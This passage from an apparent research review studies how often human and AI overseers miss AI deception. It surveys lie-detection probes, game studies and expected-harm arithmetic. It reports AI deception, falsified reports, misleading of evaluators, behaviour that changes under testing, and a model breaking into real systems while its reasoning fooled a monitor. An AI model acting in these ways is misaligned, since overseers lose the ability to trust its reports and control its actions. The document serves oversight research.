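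Players chose the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%. That is more than chance alone would easily explain, but not much better than tossing a coin. Yet the two agents wrote differently:

| | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions asked back, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

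Candussio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these differences and on the use of ellipses, and it identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time. Questions asked back were the best single clue. Simply choosing the agent that wrote less was right 60.8% of the time.

Players mostly focused on what the agents claimed. Those who asked about details of the case, such as access logs, were right in 52.8% of sessions, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Players who made direct accusations also did worse (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because an accusation gave the deceptive agent a chance to deny it convincingly. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average.

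Candussio and colleagues think people overlooked the most useful signs, which would be a low G in the lens model. But the study didn't test whether players' choices followed the hedging or the questions, so players may have noticed these signs and used them inconsistently, which would be a low Rₛ. The saved sessions contain the verdicts and text needed to test which happened.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the players. The classifier learned from hundreds of sessions labelled to show which agent was deceptive, all with the same model and the same three mysteries. Players had no training and no way of knowing that this model tends to dodge questions by asking its own. In one mystery, the truthful agent had an embarrassing shutdown to hide, so evasiveness wasn't a sure sign of guilt. The classifier shows that somebody with labelled examples of this model's behaviour could detect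 the deception. It might do much worse with another model, or with GPT-4.1 told not to ask questions.

### Signs of a role and signs of a lie

Games of Werewolf between AI players provide a larger sample in which to look for such habits. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games that 12 models played in Chinese. They mainly compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and left out players with special roles because those roles change what a player talks about.

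A classifier separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it may not have been detecting lies. The same type of classifier separated villagers from the special roles on their own side with 90% accuracy, which it could do by recognising how people talk in different roles.

Among ordinary players, wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty, with less than one extra word of each kind per thousand. Wolves also had more matches for emotional language, almost entirely because of one word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference fell from 0.139 matches per hundred words to 0.002. A wolf who calls something "too much of a coincidence" may be evaluating evidence rather than showing emotion.

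People who read whole statements found clearer differences. Three raters scored 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles, and gave wolves higher scores for over-explaining, presenting themselves as trustworthy, using emotional emphasis and talking about themselves. Five language models, each shown two labelled examples from each side, guessed the speaker's side from a single statement. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

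Cui and colleagues also had six models write statements for the same points in the games, first as villagers and then as wolves pretending to be villagers. The wolf versions contained more expressions of certainty, so the instructions seem to affect the wording. But none of the labels shows whether a statement was false, and knowing who their teammates are could change how wolves write even when they are truthful.

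The wolves' extra uncertainty is consistent with the deceptive agent's hedging in RogueAI, but their extra certainty is not. A player who treated hedging as a general sign of lying could easily misjudge who is lying.

### When the text gives nothing away

Velutharambath and colleagues found no reliable signs of deception in DeFaBel, their collection of 2,803 short arguments. The writers argued for claims they either did or didn't believe, such as that camels store water in their humps. Two of the collection's three parts are in German and the third is in English.

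They measured features that earlier research had linked to lying, including length, hedging, pronouns, emotion and variety of vocabulary. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three parts. Classifiers based on these features, language models trained on the texts, and general-purpose language models all performed close to chance. The larger models they tried, including GPT-4o, were not much better.

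The trained classifiers did find patterns in another collection, in which people argued for or against their own opinions on moral questions, and reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the classifiers succeeded by learning peculiarities of that collection. The evidence for this is fairly good, because some signs of deception in one collection were signs of honesty in another. For example, a measure of how authentic a text sounds was associated with honesty in opinion pieces but with deception in accounts of people's plans for the week.

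More recent models have performed similarly on text alone. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* tested four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on statements from five other datasets, and they were right about 54.5% of the time. Neither study tested the strongest models available by late 2026, so a better model might still find signs of deception that these missed.

DeFaBel is also an especially hard test. Honest and dishonest writers both had to make a convincing case in a few sentences, and the dishonest ones risked very little by lying. A lawyer's argument may likewise read the same whether or not the lawyer believes the client. In most spontaneous lies, by contrast, the liar has to invent what a truthful person would remember.

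Even in DeFaBel, more information would help a detector. In the dataset's two later parts, each person wrote one argument for something they believed and another for its opposite. Anyone who saw both would know that one was deceptive, although they might not know which. The near-chance results therefore apply to detectors that read one short text and know nothing else about its writer.

### Looking inside the sender

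When the sender is an AI, researchers can look for signs of lying in the network's internal activity as well as in its words. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that uses that activity to predict whether the AI is lying. The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

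*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) measured how complex a model's internal activity was when it answered factual questions truthfully and when it lied. In one test, two small open models had to invent their own lies to win a bluffing game. All 35 lies produced more complex activity than the truthful answers to the same questions, an AUROC of 1. The lies were no harder to detect when the models were told to make them sound natural.

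But the models told the truth when asked to help a teammate and lied when asked to bluff, so the measure may have detected the request to bluff rather than the lie. Nyoma acknowledges a similar problem with a probe that detected lies about science after training only on lies about geography. All the lies followed the same role-playing prompt, which the probe could have learned to detect instead.

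*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows that a high overall score can hide poor results on spontaneous lies. Its detector scored 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. More than 90% of the deceptive answers in each test came after an instruction to deceive. The detector identified these almost perfectly, but it could barely distinguish the remaining, spontaneous deceptions from the truth.

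A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a detector catches many lies at an acceptable rate of false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%. The probe measured how another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, responded to the record of the agents' actions, rather than reading the internal activity of Google's Gemini, which ran the agents. The signs of falsification must therefore have been in that record, where another reader could in principle have found them.

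Some lies can be detected from their wording alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines a test in which 125 of 139 lies by one model were denials that it knew an answer. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. Researchers should measure how well a program does with the text alone before concluding that a probe detects lies from a model's internal activity.

#### The September 2026 stress tests

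von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models and checked whether the probes could pick out the false ones.

Most probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the false answers all came from models playing a character, while the true ones all came from ordinary assistants, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed the true and false answers after the same instructions to play a character. The AUROC of one probe, which works by asking the model "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it tended to rate true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones.

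To find out why, they built tests in which a false answer had another quality that usually accompanies honesty. In one, the model was told to solve a sum and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. Nearly every earlier probe rated the wrong answer as more honest, many with AUROCs below 0.2. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which often goes together with telling the truth.

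The researchers then trained a new probe on examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the role-playing test with shared instructions and 1 on all three special tests for Llama. This is an improvement, but they had designed the training to remove the problems they were testing for, and other problems probably remain. With a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.17 on the role-playing test.

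It is also debatable whether these false answers are lies, because a model asked to play a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anybody. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer can harm a user whatever caused it. A werewolf in a game differs from the flat-earther because the werewolf knows the truth and wants the villagers to believe something else. A probe that tracks a character's beliefs might therefore still detect a werewolf's lies.

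The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for these experiments may no longer hold the beliefs they are supposedly contradicting. If training has changed what the model believes, its false statement is a mistake, and a probe that finds no sign of lying is correct.

### What a claim of undetectability needs

Repeated failures to detect a set of lies can't show that no detector would work, though one successful detector can show that the lies were detectable. The poker bluff is a rare exception because the rules and the bettor's strategy imply that it can't be detected, but this proof covers only an opponent who sees nothing except the bet. Someone who could also watch the bettor's arm might be able to detect the bluff.

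Anyone who calls a lie undetectable should name the detector, how many false alarms it was allowed, and what information it had. Researchers can check a claim such as "undetectable from a single short text by the classifiers tested on DeFaBel", but not the word "undetectable" alone.

Whether anyone could detect a lie also depends on when the detection is attempted. CTRL-D used Cicero's estimates of the players' prospects, which didn't exist when Peskov and colleagues published their games in 2020. Some lies that their model couldn't recognise may therefore have become detectable since. Detectors can also become less accurate when the senders change, so a classifier that has learned GPT-4.1's habit of answering a question with another question would have to be tested again on that model's successors.

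## Whether the gap measures danger to overseers

An overseer who believes a lie has no reason to correct it, so a high miss rate is worrying. It can also be evidence of a real ability to deceive. Suppose the same people, with the same information, read reports from two AIs and doubt the truthful reports equally often. If they miss more of one AI's lies, their d′ is lower for that AI, and it is better at deceiving them.

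These are good reasons to measure the miss rate, but not to rank AIs by it, because the harm also depends on how often an AI lies and what it lies about.

### Expected harm

On average, missed lies do this much harm:

N × p × m × h.

Here N is the number of reports (the opportunities to deceive), p is the share of reports that are deceptive, m is the miss rate, and h is the average harm from a missed lie. Doubting honest reports has a cost too, so the total is

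N × p × m × h + N × (1 − p) × F × c,

where F is the false-alarm rate and c is the cost of doubting a truthful report. That cost may be only the time spent checking, but it can be much higher. In *Four Bridges*, the game with one deadly room, Casey and colleagues found that players who challenged honest warnings entered that room about twice as often as those who didn't.

Suppose two AIs each write 10,000 reports. One rarely lies but usually isn't caught when it does, while the other lies often and a larger share of its lies are caught.

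| | Rare liar | Frequent liar |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of lying | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Lies told | 10 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate | 95% | 40% |
| Lies missed | 9.5 | 400 |

The overseer misses a larger share of the rare liar's lies but believes 42 times as many lies from the frequent liar. If every missed lie does the same harm, the frequent liar is 42 times as harmful. The rare liar is more harmful if its missed lies each do, on average, more than 42 times as much harm. For example, the frequent liar might exaggerate how thoroughly it tested minor changes, costing $100 per missed lie, while the rare liar hides security flaws that cost $10,000 each. The frequent liar's missed lies would then cost $40,000 in total, and the rare liar's $95,000.

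The formula multiplies averages, so it is accurate only if lies that cost a lot are as easy to catch as lies that cost little. Suppose an AI tells ten lies, five that would cost $1,000 each and five that would cost $100,000 each, and the overseer misses five of them. The formula gives an expected loss of $252,500. But the loss is $5,000 if the overseer misses only the $1,000 lies and $500,000 if they miss only the $100,000 lies. An AI that lies only when a lot is at stake and checking is difficult will do more harm than you would expect from the overseer's average miss rate.

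The miss rates in the table could differ even if both AIs lie equally well, because the overseer is more suspicious of the frequent liar. If it doubts 1% of the rare liar's truthful reports and 33% of the frequent liar's, it tells lies from truth about equally well for both (d′ is about 0.7). Becoming equally suspicious of the rare liar would catch 5.5 more lies on average but add about 3,200 false alarms, or nearly 600 for each extra lie caught. The same change in threshold for the frequent liar adds only about five false alarms per extra lie caught. A sensible overseer therefore trusts a mostly honest AI more, and misses a larger share of the few lies it tells.

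### Repeated lies

An AI that has to lie repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If the overseer misses 80% of lies and detections are independent, ten lies will all go undetected only 11% of the time. With a 95% miss rate, that rises to about 60%.

Repetition matters even more if the overseer shuts down an AI after catching it once. The frequent liar would then get away with an average of 0.7 lies before being caught, instead of 400, while the rare liar would get away with about 7.6 of its ten. That would make the rare liar more dangerous, even if all the lies are equally harmful. But the overseer would have to confirm that a suspected report is false before shutting down the AI, because with 3,000 false alarms it can't treat each suspicion as proof.

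The lies may not be independent either. If an overseer misses every lie on half of all topics, which they can't check, and 60% of lies on the rest, the average miss rate is still 80%. But if an AI tells ten lies about one topic chosen at random, all ten will pass about 50% of the time, compared with 11% if the lies were independent. Italy's false messages about a draw in Diplomacy were similarly linked. But repeated lies can also be easier to catch, because they may contradict one another.

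None of this offers much protection against an AI that needs to lie only once. An overseer who misses 80% of lies has an 80% chance of missing that one. If the AI has been honest until then, the overseer has no earlier lies to learn from and may have become less careful.

### How an overseer differs from a game player

Diplomacy and Werewolf players know that their opponents have reasons to lie. An overseer who reads mostly honest reports may be less alert and miss more lies. But people may distrust an AI because it is an AI, which may be one reason Diplomacy players suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as each other's. An overseer's miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than a player's.

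An overseer with enough time can usually check an AI's logs, use a second detector or repeat the work. Checking 10,000 reports at ten minutes each would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year.

An overseer's greatest disadvantage may be having to judge work they couldn't do themselves. An experienced Diplomacy player understands the board about as well as the person lying to them. But someone checking a long proof or a large program may understand it much less well than the AI that wrote it, and so may be unable to tell a false claim about it from a true one.

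### A simulated supervisor

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated oversight more closely than a party game does. A language model worked through 14 consulting tasks for a startup, while a second model, GPT-5-mini, supervised it. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding, added pressure. After each attempt at a task, the supervisor updated its trust in the worker on a scale from −1 to 1. Its instructions described several forms of deception to watch for.

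After each run, a third model, GPT-5, read the whole history and decided which attempts were deceptive. In a check on 155 rounds, this auditor agreed fairly well with human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Eleven models played the worker, with 20 runs each. These are five of them:

| Worker | Deceptive attempts | Supervisor's trust | Supervisor's satisfaction with the work |
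|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | +0.09 | +0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | +0.46 | +0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | −0.21 | +0.16 |
| o3 | 41% | +0.30 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | +0.31 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the supervisor trusted deceptive models less. Across the eleven models, the correlation between deception and trust is about −0.8. But OpenAI's o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and still earned more trust. The supervisor also trusted o3 far more than DeepSeek V3.1, which deceived no more often than o3 did.

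The supervisor's satisfaction with the work may explain this. Across the eleven models, satisfaction and trust correlated at about 0.99, so the supervisor mostly trusted the workers whose output it liked. The instructions created part of this link by telling the supervisor that poor work could reduce trust and that discovered deception should reduce satisfaction. Still, if a human manager also tended to trust workers whose output they liked, a competent model that sometimes deceives could benefit.

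The trust score covers the whole relationship, so it doesn't measure how often the supervisor missed a deception. A supervisor that trusted o3 overall may still have doubted some of its claims. Xu and colleagues could have measured the miss rate by asking the supervisor after each attempt whether it thought the worker was deceiving it.

The deceptive attempts also varied in severity, which the auditor rated from 0 to 4. After the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the round when citing files from earlier rounds, it kept leaving the round out while claiming to have "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability". A Qwen model invented a statistic about why customers were leaving, which could have affected the company's strategy. Claude Sonnet 4 deceived slightly less often than Gemini but more seriously when it did (2.46 against 1.89), so their average severity over all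 attempts, deceptive or not, was almost the same (0.54 against 0.55).

The auditor found deception in 64% of GPT-4o's attempts when it had the whole history, but in only 51% when it judged just the step after each pressure event. Across four models, the average difference was 7 percentage points. The supervisor was a smaller model than the auditor and had only summaries of older exchanges, so it may have missed deception that a better-equipped overseer would have caught. It also couldn't dismiss the worker, so a worker it caught could carry on.

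### Approving wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that measured what people missed when they had to check difficult work quickly. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

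| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward designed for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they correspond to miss rates, because the evaluators failed to notice errors. The evaluators hadn't simply become more trusting, since that would have made them approve more right answers too, yet in the first row their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% while the models' accuracy barely changed. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

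Researchers often cited the experiment as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The system that assigned rewards didn't see the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

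After Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in the version with the general reward and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. Some of the improvement came from changes other than restoring the passages. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, though the model learned little.

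The original results with human evaluators still show that people with little time can approve many wrong answers, and that a badly designed reward can make this worse. They are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF makes it worse. They are also not evidence about lying, because a model that never saw the relevant part of a passage was mostly guessing. It did mislead evaluators, however, when it invented quotations to support its guess.

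*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general concern. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. The ratings measure evaluators' satisfaction, however, so they don't show whether anyone believed a particular false claim.

### When the AI recognises a test

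The formula can also fail if an AI behaves differently in tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. With 10,000 reports and an 80% miss rate, there would be 2,000 missed lies instead of the 400 expected from the test.

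Averaging over more trials doesn't solve this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove it with two imaginary models, one that always shows the behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use, and one that shows it half the time in both. If half the trials are tests, both models average 50%, so researchers have to report the two conditions separately to tell the models apart.

A model may behave better or worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions have no consequences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning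 for such mentions won't catch every case.

Games that assign deceptive roles show little about how often a model would choose to lie. The share of its lies that go undetected may be more informative, but that could also change if the model chose when to lie.

### Harm without concealment

An AI can also do serious harm without hiding anything. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

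Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions. Because there were no lies to miss, the formula gives an expected harm of zero. Oversight still failed, for other reasons. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents, which happened in January, and staff found it only in August.

The PyPI incident also shows how hard it can be to assign the sender label. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic at first took such statements to show what its models believed, but now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, the model wrote that it might do more harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

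Anthropic's researchers had the full transcript, could rerun the model from any point and could examine its internal activity. They concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and found only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state. Calling the statements lies would therefore require guessing about intent, though the label "honest mistakes" would overlook how conveniently the model interpreted the evidence.

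The statements misled a monitor, whether or not they were sincere. When Anthropic later tested an AI monitor on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. In another of the incidents, the monitor probably would have noticed nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An overseer could therefore run a monitor both with and without the AI's reasoning.

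### No sender label in deployment

In ordinary use, nobody labels which of an AI's statements are lies. An overseer who has confirmed five lies in 10,000 reports might have missed five others or 95 others. The miss rate would be 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, but the overseer's records would be the same in both.

Thoroughly checking a random sample of reports would help the overseer estimate how often the AI lies. If all 300 reports in a sample are honest, the true rate of lying is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But a 1% rate would still mean 100 lies in 10,000 reports. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the overseer would need to check about 3,000 reports and find no lies. Both calculations assume that the checks never miss a lie.

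The overlap between what two detectors catch can be used to estimate roughly how many lies there are in total, just as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This method can be tested on the Diplomacy test games, because the number of lies is known. Receivers caught 42 lies, Peskov and colleagues' model caught 38, and 10 lies were caught by both. The estimate is therefore 42 × 38 / 10, or about 160 lies, while senders had marked 207. The estimate is too low when both detectors tend to catch the same easy lies, and it leaves out any kind of lie that neither ever catches. In deployment, someone would also have to confirm each lie before counting it.

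Detectors that examine an AI's internal activity aren't yet good enough to replace the sender label. Von Klinski and colleagues examined eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one of their three special tests.

An overseer who has the facts an AI was supposed to report can look for misleading answers without establishing intent. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to split the source material into single facts and weight each from 1 to 3 by importance. A second model gives each fact four scores from 0 to 1, for how far the answer omits, distorts, sidesteps or obscures it. *DECOR* averages the four scores for each fact, then combines the averages according to the facts' weights. In one example, an answer promoting a college leaves out its lack of elite partnerships and talks about mentoring to distract from low enrolment. *DECOR* did better than the other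 text-based methods tested.

However, averaging can make a serious omission look minor. Suppose an answer should cover three facts with weights 3, 2 and 1, and it omits the most important one but reports the others accurately. The omitted fact scores 1 for omission and 0 on the other three measures, an average of 0.25, so the overall score is (3 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.125 out of 1. Cai and colleagues also tried using the highest of the four scores instead of the average, which gives 0.5 in this example. Neither version distinguishes deceit from carelessness, but an overseer may not need that distinction to decide whether to rely on a report.

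### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first report how often an AI chooses to deceive separately from how well it deceives. In *LieCraft*, a game by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), five players secretly choose whether to cooperate on a mission or sabotage it, in settings such as a hospital or an insurance company. The results separate how often each model chooses sabotage, how well it deceives and how accurately it accuses others. But Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that saboteurs would expect to score 3 to 10 points more than cooperators. A model that chooses sabotage may just be trying to win, and might not deceive anyone without that incentive.

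The rest of the formula needs further information:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Counts of lies caught, lies missed, truths doubted and truths believed | A miss rate alone doesn't separate skill from suspicion |
| How researchers decided that a message was deceptive | Counting omissions can change the base rate severalfold |
| The receiver's time, records, tools and expertise | A hurried player may miss a lie that a log would expose |
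| Miss rates for minor and serious lies separately | The costliest lies may be the hardest to catch |
| Results for each receiver, topic and series of related lies | Ten messages about one false plan aren't ten independent tests |
| What happened after a receiver caught a lie | Catching a lie limits harm only if somebody acts on it |
| Results in test-like and ordinary conditions separately | An average can hide a large difference between them |

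Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a test can show that a model is able to do something under the test's conditions, even if the model behaves differently elsewhere. Claims about how often it does so in ordinary use are weaker, and a claim that the rate is below a safety limit may be wrong altogether. If villagers in Werewolf miss 80% of a model's lies, the model can deceive those villagers. To find out how many lies its overseers would miss, researchers would have to test the overseers, with their usual tools and deadlines, on reports that somebody else has already checked.
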